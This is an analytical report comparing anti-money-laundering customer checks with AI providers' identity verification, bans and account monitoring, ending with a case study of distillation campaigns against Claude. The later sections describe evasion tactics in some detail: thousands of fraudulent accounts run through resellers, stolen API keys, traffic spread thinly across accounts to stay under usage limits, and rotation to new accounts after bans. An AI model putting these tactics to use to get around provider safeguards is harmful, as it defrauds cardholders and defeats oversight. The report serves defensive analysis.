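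The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant asked for a company, mentioned taxes and confidentiality, and asked what ID the firm would need. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to different versions of the email. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

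Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper ID and 22% asked for none at all. The results for the mainly non-US sample show how little the customer's risk mattered:

| Customer | Emails sent | Share answered | No ID required (share of emails) | Certified ID required (share of emails) | Certified ID required (share of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 55% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
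| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |

Firms demanded certified ID from the corrupt-looking customer less often than from the low-risk one, which worried Findley and colleagues. The gap arose almost entirely because fewer firms answered the corrupt-looking customer. Those that did answer asked him for certified ID about as often as they asked anyone else. They seem to have sent everyone the same list of documents, which is still a failure of the risk-based approach, though less alarming than asking riskier customers for less.

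Firms probably ignored some of the emails out of caution, since the researchers assigned the emails at random and firms answered the riskier ones less often. But caution doesn't explain most of the silence, because more than 90% of the firms that had ignored every earlier email also ignored a harmless question.

The results also differed between countries. A customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer without ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the separate US sample of 1,722 firms, only 10 replies asked for certified ID. The United States did not regulate firms that sell shell companies at the time, while several places that regulated them had nearly perfect records. Reminding firms of the FATF's rules made little difference, but when the email to US firms mentioned enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the share offering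 a company without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. A duty to check customers seems to work better when firms fear the enforcer.

A repeat in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a different pool of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real. But many countries had tightened their rules in the meantime, so we would expect some sign of improvement. One popular reform was the public register of beneficial owners, which often accepted entries without checking them, including one in the UK for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

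### Shell companies at the bank

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed a dozen real companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking them to open accounts for the companies. Some companies came from places considered low risk (Australia and New Zealand), and others from places associated with tax evasion (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles), corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh) or terrorism (Pakistan) (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). Some emails also said that the owner insisted on secrecy. The researchers varied the company's revenue between $500,000 and $30 million to see whether banks would take more risk for a richer customer.

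About 23% of the emails got a reply, according to an early draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), *Behavioral Institutionalism*. Banks refused the Pakistani entities and the secretive owners more often. Otherwise, risk made little difference, and revenue made none. When a customer looked dangerous, banks tended to turn it away instead of asking more questions. The early draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the abstract that Findley and colleagues later published with their data describes them as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects.

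About a third of the replies that asked for ID did not say the ID had to be the beneficial owner's, so a criminal could have sent an employee's passport and stayed hidden. A model provider that checks only the passport of whoever opens the account would make the same mistake.

Both experiments mainly measured what firms and banks said in emails that they would require. A bank might ask for more when a customer actually applies, so real checks could be somewhat better than these results suggest. Banks can also fail to monitor customers after accepting them, as TD Bank did. It pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The Justice Department found that the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions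 over ten years, during which its anti-money-laundering programme looked adequate on paper.

### How much criminal money the checks stop

The best-known estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that the worldwide effort against money laundering affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the underlying figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

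Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive. Nobody knows how much criminals earn. The United Nations estimates that they launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year, so the $3 billion intercepted would be 0.15% to 0.4% of the total. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) reports other estimates of the share intercepted, ranging from 0.2% to 1.1%. All these shares are tiny, so a better estimate of criminal income would probably not show that the system is effective.

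A more serious weakness is that seizures don't measure deterrence. Suppose strict checks persuaded half of all drug dealers to quit because they couldn't bank their money. Authorities would have less to seize, so the checks might look less effective by this measure even though they had reduced drug dealing.

Seizures also don't measure how useful bank reports are as evidence. In a US government survey of more than 5,000 people at six law enforcement agencies, 72% said they had used such reports in existing cases. The Internal Revenue Service says that over three years, more than 83% of the criminal investigations it recommended for prosecution had a related report on file for the main subject. This second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes routine reports of large cash transactions and a report could be on file without having helped anyone.

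The criminologists Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found no sign that money laundering had declined or become harder, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). They accepted, however, that the reports help investigators. The checks therefore appear to help police identify people afterwards much more than they keep criminals out. If the same holds for AI, a verified name on an API account may be most useful after someone has misused the account.

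### Cutting off sellers of fake pills and software

Payment checks look much more effective against people who need to take money from the public. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed the banking relationships of counterfeit drug and software sellers for two years. These sellers advertised through spam and rigged search results, and usually worked through affiliate programmes, in which many independent advertisers send customers to one organisation. That organisation supplies the goods, takes the card payments and pays the advertisers a commission.

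The researchers bought goods from the sellers and traced the payments to particular banks. They combined this with data on efforts by brand owners and card networks to shut the sellers down. A software company, for instance, could buy a fake copy of its own product, find out which acquirer had processed the payment, and complain to Visa, which could then press the acquirer to close the account.

Closing one merchant account could hurt every advertiser who depended on it. The sellers also had few banks to turn to. In a study published the year before, Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods they tracked. A spammer can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but needs a bank's approval to replace a merchant account. In 2015, Google credited its academic partners with disrupting payments to illegal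 pharmacies and counterfeit software sellers.

Closing an account restricts its user much less if the user can replace it quickly. If a merchant account lasts 30 days on average and a new one takes another 30 days to get, the seller can take cards only half the time. If an API account also lasts 30 days but takes ten minutes to replace, its user is without access only about 0.02% of the time. To halve that user's access by detecting misuse faster, the provider would have to close each account after ten minutes on average. Making accounts slower to replace would probably be easier, but providers struggle to do this when people can buy fake accounts.

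This worked better than banks' own screening, which catches little, partly because the brand owners started with a seller they already knew was bad and traced it to its account. Nearly all their complaints would therefore have been correct, whereas a bank has to find a few launderers among millions of ordinary customers. Tracing a chatbot toy to an API account would work the same way, but the method wouldn't help against someone who uses a model privately to write malware and has no product for investigators to buy.

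But sellers responded to the closures by looking for other ways to take payments, so brand owners had to keep buying and complaining. A seller's lost income also doesn't prove that harm fell, because some customers may have bought fake pills elsewhere.

### Spending and false alerts

Financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, according to a LexisNexis survey that Judge and Kashyap cite. LexisNexis sells compliance products, so it has an interest in the subject. Banks also find it hard to separate this spending from other compliance spending.

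The number of suspicious activity reports has grown even faster than the spending. US institutions filed just over 60,000 in 1996, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022. Part of the increase comes from better software and from new duties on businesses other than banks. But a bank can also be fined for missing a suspicious customer and loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent one, so it has a strong incentive to report too much.

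Most alerts never become reports. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking lobby, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, a rate of 4%. Among institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 would have led to a follow-up.

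A banking lobby that wants lighter rules has an incentive to understate the share of useful alerts, and police can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, employees had to review more than 15 million alerts that led to no report. This is another case of the base-rate problem, and few AI companies would pay for this much review of ordinary API accounts.

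### Lawful customers whom nobody will serve

Banks sometimes avoid the work of checking risky customers by ending or restricting relationships with broad categories of customers instead of managing each customer's risk. The US Treasury calls this de-risking, and found in its 2023 strategy on the subject that it particularly affected smaller money-transfer businesses, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through the United States.

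The Treasury concluded that profitability was the main reason banks drop customers. Suppose a small money-transfer business earns its bank $6,000 a year but needs $10,000 worth of extra checks. The bank would lose $4,000 a year by keeping it, even if it were sure the business was honest. The bank has no financial reason to consider the harm to a family in Somalia that can no longer receive money from a relative. Whole countries can suffer too. South Sudan has trouble getting international finance because it can't meet the FATF's standards.

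Payment companies have also cut off lawful content. In July 2025, they pressured the game stores Steam and itch.io after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, complained about games that depicted rape and incest. Steam removed some adult games. Itch.io hid all its adult works from search during a review, including many that had nothing to do with the complaint. Creators of these works lost sales, though no one had accused them of breaking a law.

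It was also hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases on its network. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that processors and their banks had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Game developers therefore had nobody obvious to appeal to. The same could happen in AI if a model provider threatened a gateway and the gateway responded by dropping every customer in a sensitive field, such as sexual health or security research.

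US regulators are now trying to correct some of this. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule to reduce the burden on financial institutions and focus their programmes on the greatest risks. Banks should base account closures on a risk assessment, not outside pressure, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that, under the proposal, a programme can be effective without catching every illicit transaction. That could make banks less afraid to keep unusual customers, though it wouldn't make small customers profitable.

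### What model providers lack

US law requires casinos, insurers and securities brokers, as well as banks, to run anti-money-laundering programmes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). This requirement doesn't cover model providers. They must obey sanctions law like any other US company, but they have no general legal duty to identify developers or their owners, although lawmakers have proposed such duties. A provider that checks carefully therefore risks losing impatient customers to one that doesn't.

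Providers also have no shared list like MATCH that they must all search before opening an account. If OpenAI bans a developer for fraud, the developer can apply to Google the same day, and Google may not know about the ban. A shared list would fix this but would also spread wrongful bans, so it would need narrow criteria for listing and a quick way to correct errors.

Bank supervisors routinely inspect banks' customer checks, but no regulator does the same for US model providers. Inspectors can miss enormous failures for years, as they did at TD Bank, though that case ended in a penalty large enough for other banks to notice. When a model provider's screening fails, outsiders such as PIRG usually have to discover it, and the provider decides what to change.

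Model providers have no common standard of proof. Under the FATF's standards, a bank needs reliable evidence of the beneficial owner's identity, such as a verified copy of a passport, and Mastercard defines how many chargebacks are excessive. Some model providers now ask certain API customers for ID, but each chooses which customers to ask and how much evidence of misuse justifies a ban. A security researcher could therefore lose an account at one provider for work that another accepts.

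## Identity checks for API accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for ID, although the law doesn't generally require it. OpenAI began requiring a government ID for some of its API models in April 2025, and Anthropic began checking the IDs of some Claude users a year later. Both use Persona, a company that verifies people's identities for other businesses.

### OpenAI's Verified Organization status

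OpenAI offered developers "Verified Organization" status as a way to reach its most advanced models. It said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. One person verified their organisation with an ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

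OpenAI sent developers to Persona's website to photograph their ID and take a selfie. Persona typically compares the details on the ID with official databases, checks that the selfie shows a live person, and matches the face to the portrait on the ID. This is Persona's own description, which a developer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*.

The same thread lists what OpenAI withheld from unverified developers at first. OpenAI said that some developers would have to verify before using gpt-image-1, and its *Image generation* gives a similar warning for newer image models. A user in another thread, *Cannot Access Business Tier or Fine-Tune GPT-4.1 / GPT-4o / o1*, said that verification was also required for GPT-5 and for fine-tuning o4-mini, which means training it further on a developer's own examples.

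| Model or feature | Who had to verify |
|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Developers in usage tiers 1 to 3 |
| Summaries of these models' reasoning | Developers in tiers 4 and 5 too |
| Streaming o3's answers as it writes them | All developers |
| gpt-image-1 (April 2025) | Some developers |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) and fine-tuning of o4-mini | Developers generally, according to a forum user |
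| GPT Image 2.5 (September 2026) | Some developers |

OpenAI didn't tell IT Brew which threats it had in mind. But in January 2025, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw people believed to be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The restrictions partly fit a fear of copying, because someone training a rival model can learn more from a model's reasoning than from its answers alone, and even OpenAI's larger customers needed ID to see the reasoning summaries. The restrictions on image models suggest a different worry, such as faked pictures of real people.

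Spending enough money could replace the ID check for o3 itself. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in the thread *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, most developers in tiers 4 and 5 could use the model, while those in lower tiers had to verify their identity. Developers move up the tiers by buying more credit. The rule has some basis, since a long payment history gives OpenAI more traffic to examine, but a company that wants to copy a model can afford the higher tiers more easily than a student can.

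### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI now distinguishes business verification from identity verification, and may require either or both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*.

To verify its business with OpenAI, a tutoring company would give its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, a description of its activities or intended use of OpenAI, and, if asked, a tax or registration number. It may also have to send official documents and show that the person applying is authorized to do so. OpenAI can check this information against registration or tax records and run "compliance or risk screening", though it doesn't explain what it screens for. Its list of requirements doesn't mention beneficial owners, whom a bank would have to identify.

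The question about intended use restores a small part of the old GPT-3 application form, but not the video that showed reviewers the product working.

To verify their identity, a person needs a physical, unexpired government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI refuses scans and digital driving licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may get them blocked. This seems stricter than the original rule, because OpenAI no longer says that an ID can be reused after 90 days. A freelancer who manages API accounts for three clients would presumably need someone at two of those clients to verify instead.

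OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of the models that require verification, so a developer may discover the requirement only when a request fails. Approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and developers need separate approval to use OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity and biology models.

OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result and it won't give details about a particular decision. Some applicants can retry or appeal, depending on which verification process they went through. Those who fail keep the access they already had, so a refusal does much less harm than a ban. The tutoring company could keep using an older model, although a competitor with the newer one might take its customers.

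### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic's checks started with individual users. A spokesperson said they applied to "a small number of cases" in which an account's activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update. Users may also have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks. The privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 covered ID checks for Free, Pro and Max accounts but not for business or API customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

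By August, Anthropic had added business verification. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it must show a physical ID, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic doesn't say which organisations it will ask, but they could well include API developers.

OpenAI mostly asks for ID based on what a developer wants to use, while Anthropic often asks based on what a user has done. Anthropic's approach spares most honest customers the check, and misuse should be more common among the people it does ask. But someone whose account is wrongly flagged has to hand over a passport to keep using it, and a passport is little help in determining whether the suspicious activity was innocent.

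Anthropic is more lenient than OpenAI when a check fails for clerical reasons. Users get several attempts and can then ask staff for help. They can still lose their accounts after passing. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, from June, listed being under 18 among the reasons for bans, and an ID with a birth date would show a user's age.

OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't ask for ID when the consumer group PIRG opened developer accounts for its tests of toys, though Google and xAI might ask for it later. So a developer can evidently build at least a simple chatbot on OpenAI's API without ID.

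### What an ID check proves

If an employee of the tutoring company passes both of OpenAI's checks, OpenAI has good evidence that the ID is genuine, that the employee's face matches it, and that the company exists in official records. But OpenAI doesn't know who will control the account next month. The employee could give the API key to a contractor, or could be acting for someone who paid them to apply.

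The check also can't show what the company will do with the model. A company can say it makes spelling games and then ask for help with malware. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's check a "baby step". She told IT Brew that criminals can hijack a verified user's credentials, and that companies also need to watch for unusual behaviour.

The best argument for ID checks is that they make bans harder to escape. Without them, a banned developer needs only a new email address and perhaps another card. If each person can verify only one organisation, the developer has to find another person willing to show their face and passport. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to use the checks to tie each developer to one organisation and to keep out malicious developers, including those from hostile countries.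 Networks that buy or rent other people's accounts weaken this protection, but they have to pay for each new identity.

ID checks would probably not have stopped a careless developer such as FoloToy, which sold its teddy bear under its own name.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any measure of whether its ID checks reduced misuse. As with its GPT-3 review, OpenAI could have tested this with a randomized trial, by requiring ID from only half of developers at first. Comparing misuse in the months before and after the checks began would give much weaker evidence, because OpenAI also released new models and may have changed its monitoring.

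Even a randomized trial of ID checks would overstate their benefit to the public, because some people who refused to show OpenAI their ID would misuse another company's model instead.

### Identifiers for end users

OpenAI learns nothing about a developer's customers by checking the developer's passport. For information about customers, it relies on safety identifiers that developers can choose to attach to requests.

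In a homework app, for example, the developer's server could run a pupil's email address through a hash function, which turns it into a string of random-looking characters. The same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can see that 40 requests came from one pupil without receiving the pupil's name or address. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a code for that visit instead. The identifier replaced an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

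Hashing gives only partial privacy, because someone who already has a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the developer mixes a secret into the hash.

If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident, it blocks that user's identifier. OpenAI currently does this for suspicious biology or chemistry activity. Since June 2026, developers have been able to see requests blocked by identifier on a dashboard, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

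OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier. If it blocks a chemistry student by mistake, the developer may have to assign the student a new one to restore access. The system works well only if the developer is honest, because a dishonest developer could do the same for a real abuser or invent a new identifier for every request.

Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes the company's more detailed version, in which a developer registers a customer and sends that customer's profile number with each request. The profile can include a country, an account status and a hashed email address, which the developer supplies and Anthropic does not verify.

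According to Anthropic, a profile can represent a person using the developer's product or a company to which the developer resells access to Claude. Anthropic can attach an approval to a profile, and its *Create User Profile* includes an example with an active "cyber" approval. A security firm that reaches Claude through a reseller could therefore have its own approval without the reseller's other customers getting the same access. The developer can also give the customer a link to enrol in an Anthropic programme, so Anthropic can deal with a customer it would otherwise know only from the developer's description.

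### Developers the checks turned away

Forum posts include examples of developers who seemed honest but failed OpenAI's check. We can't estimate from these posts how often this happens, because people who passed in five minutes had little reason to post.

In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer who signed himself Mike L wrote that Persona confirmed his ID on August 8, 2025, but OpenAI still refused him access. He said that OpenAI gave no reason and did not let him try again, that his projects had stopped, and that he was switching to competitors.

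OpenAI may have had a good reason. Its risk screening could have found something that Persona's check didn't cover, and a detailed explanation can help an abuser prepare a better application. But that doesn't justify withholding the reason for every failure. Telling applicants that their address doesn't match the official record would help honest applicants a lot and abusers only a little, since OpenAI already publishes a list of common reasons for failure.

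Other developers seem to have run into ordinary software faults. One reported in *Organization verified but require a verification* that OpenAI's settings page showed the organisation as verified, but the API refused to run gpt-image-1 on the grounds that the organisation was unverified. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer whose first photo was blurry got an expired link on the next attempt, and refreshing it produced the same link. Another applicant blamed a mismatch in the language the text-reading software expected. The reply in *Requesting Staff Assistance* was that OpenAI didn't support retries and its support staff couldn't reset the check.

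These failures also affect developers who haven't experienced one. A solo startup developer wrote in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that the ID requirement and reports of mistaken blocks had made alternatives to OpenAI worth spending time on, because a sudden ban would leave customers without a service.

OpenAI's list of supported countries excludes people without ID from one of them, regardless of what they plan to build. OpenAI accepts residence permits, so a programmer who has moved to a supported country may be able to use a permit from there instead of a foreign passport. Someone still living in an unsupported country usually has no such document. A front company can get around the rule by hiring someone with an acceptable ID, but an honest student is unlikely to do that.

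### The risk of giving ID to a vendor

Developers who object to handing over their ID have some reason to worry. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Discord said the hackers had breached 5CA, an outside company, and that the breach affected only users who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams.

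The Discord case suggests that appeals can be a weak point, because staff may need to look at an ID again after the automated check. Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the images. Persona keeps them, and Anthropic's staff can view them there when reviewing an appeal. This leaves fewer copies to steal but makes Persona a more attractive target, since it collects IDs for many companies.

Persona had a much less serious security lapse in February 2026. Researchers found that it had left source maps, which make a site's compressed browser code easy to read, on a public test site. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers' post. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, confirms the exposure but says it included no customer data or passwords. Harris blames an unclear policy and a lack of automatic scanning.

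The exposed code showed that Persona offers 269 kinds of checks, including searches for bad press and comparisons of faces with watchlists. Persona says no customer uses all of them, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). One of the researchers, vmfunc, complained that the first reply from Persona's chief executive didn't mention something called "openai-watchlistdb". The name suggests a watchlist connected with OpenAI but doesn't show what the list contained or how anyone used it. OpenAI could settle some of these doubts by telling developers which of Persona's checks it uses.

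Developers also can't easily find out how long a company will keep their data. Anthropic sets Persona's retention limits, but its help page doesn't state them, as ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out. In June, Anthropic said verification data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic, except where the law required disclosure. By August it had replaced Persona's name in that promise with "our fraud prevention partners", which could mean that more companies handle the data.

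Deleting everything immediately would conflict with a rule like OpenAI's, because someone has to keep a record of which IDs have already been used. A hashed document number might be enough for that record, and it would be much less useful to a thief than a photo of a passport and a face.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It introduced ID checks near the end of this period, but the increase doesn't show whether they work. Anthropic may have gained users or improved its detection, and a few operators opening accounts in bulk could be responsible for millions of bans.

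In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 (10.6%) of the 398,000 bans that users appealed, compared with 1,700 (3.3%) of 52,000 in the previous six months. Anthropic may have made more mistaken bans in 2026 or become more willing to reverse them.

The number of reversed bans is only a minimum count of the honest people turned away, because users appealed 3.5% of bans. It also leaves out people who failed an ID check or never tried it because they didn't want to send Persona their passport.

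The number of wrongful bans can be roughly estimated from the 42,000 reversals, but the result depends on how many wrongly banned users appeal. If half of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80% of those bans and uphold every correct ban, the reversals would imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only a tenth appeal, the estimate rises to 525,000, or 4.6%.

We can't apply the 10.6% reversal rate to all 11.4 million bans, because people who think they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal than people who run a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having staff re-examine a random sample of a few thousand bans, including those that nobody appealed.

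## Fake accounts, resellers and stolen keys

An ID check shows a provider who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. For example, in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Microsoft had already sued a group that made abusive images with API keys stolen from honest customers.

### Training a rival model on Claude's answers

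Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that wants its model to get better at fixing software can send Claude 100,000 programming problems, save the answers, and train its model to produce similar ones. It can also have Claude grade its model's attempts, then train the model to get higher grades. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

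Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including the original three.

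| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
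| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | not named | no count given |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times February's total. Anthropic may have become better at detecting these campaigns, so the real increase could be smaller. But the stricter checks it announced in February evidently didn't stop them.

The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past censors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

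### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through unofficial resellers, which open large numbers of accounts and sell access to them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

Each account could therefore look unremarkable. The February figures imply an average of under 700 exchanges per account. In one later ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or five or six per account per day, and a student might easily send more. A usage limit low enough to catch those accounts would also have caught a great many honest customers.

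The requests looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. To connect the accounts to a company, Anthropic used internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and reports from other businesses that had seen the same activity. It said some details identified particular DeepSeek researchers and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

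These signals vary in strength. A shared payment card shows that two accounts are connected but not who is behind them. Work on coding tools doesn't identify a company either, since several might be building them at the same time. Details that match named employees are much better evidence. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it didn't publish the underlying records.

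Some support came from the US government in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun, of distilling Claude and other American models, including OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's. But it is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

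### Bans and stricter checks

Banning accounts did little to slow Alibaba, which had been using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second set when Anthropic banned them. Losing a merchant account hurt sellers of fake pills because they needed a bank's approval to get another, but Alibaba already had replacement accounts. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic couldn't treat each account as belonging to one company.

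Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so it can act against all of them together. It also requires ID from some users who show signs of reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail the check.

In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people used most often to open fraudulent accounts. The change makes sense, but it means more checks for the students, researchers and new companies these programmes are presumably meant to help. Location is also a poor basis for suspicion, because most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic has many honest customers.

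The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed. Such an account could belong to a reseller, but it could also belong to an honest company that has just moved a busy product from another provider. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. This seems worse than a ban for anyone wrongly suspected. A tutoring company banned by mistake would know it had a problem and could appeal, but one that received altered answers would keep giving pupils worse explanations without knowing why.

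Anthropic also now gives every customer a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved conversations less useful for training models. This spares honest developers an ID check, but those who relied on the full reasoning lose it too.

### What resellers' customers receive

A programmer in Shanghai who buys Claude from an unofficial reseller gets access that Anthropic won't sell directly. But the reseller can read everything that passes through its accounts. According to Anthropic, resellers often save customers' conversations without telling them, and some sell the conversations to AI companies. SenseTime used transcripts bought this way for distillation.

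MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that hid the connection. The reseller offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. That seems likely, but the hidden ownership is better evidence than the selection of models, because a reseller might offer only American models if its customers can buy Chinese ones elsewhere.

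Customers can also receive a different model from the one they chose. Moonshot forwarded some requests for its own Kimi model to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same to some of its customers. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company unknowingly sent internal code and working passwords from several businesses to Anthropic. A reseller could just as easily pass off a cheap model as Claude, and many customers would struggle to tell.

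People outside China also had their data exposed. Xiaomi sent Claude its customers' conversations with Xiaomi's own models, many of which took place through gateways popular in the United States and Europe. The conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, who may not have broken any rules.

Anthropic's investigation added to the loss of privacy. Its staff learned enough about these conversations to describe several in a public report, although the people who wrote them had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. Some of that scrutiny was probably necessary to discover the forwarding, but the loss of privacy is still a drawback of monitoring.

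### Misuse or competition

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the accusations when TechInformed reported on them in February. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers might advise a company to stay silent whether or not the accusations were true.

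The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese AI. He also said, correctly, that distillation is common throughout the industry. He is hardly neutral, though, since Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. Fortune (2026) likewise presented the case as a dispute over where theft ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic's position is also awkward because AI companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking.

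How the companies got access is easier to judge than distillation itself. Resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and used API keys belonging to real businesses. This harms the cardholders and key owners whatever the traffic is for. If MiniMax had bought access under its own name and trained on the answers, the dispute would mainly have been about a breach of contract between competitors.

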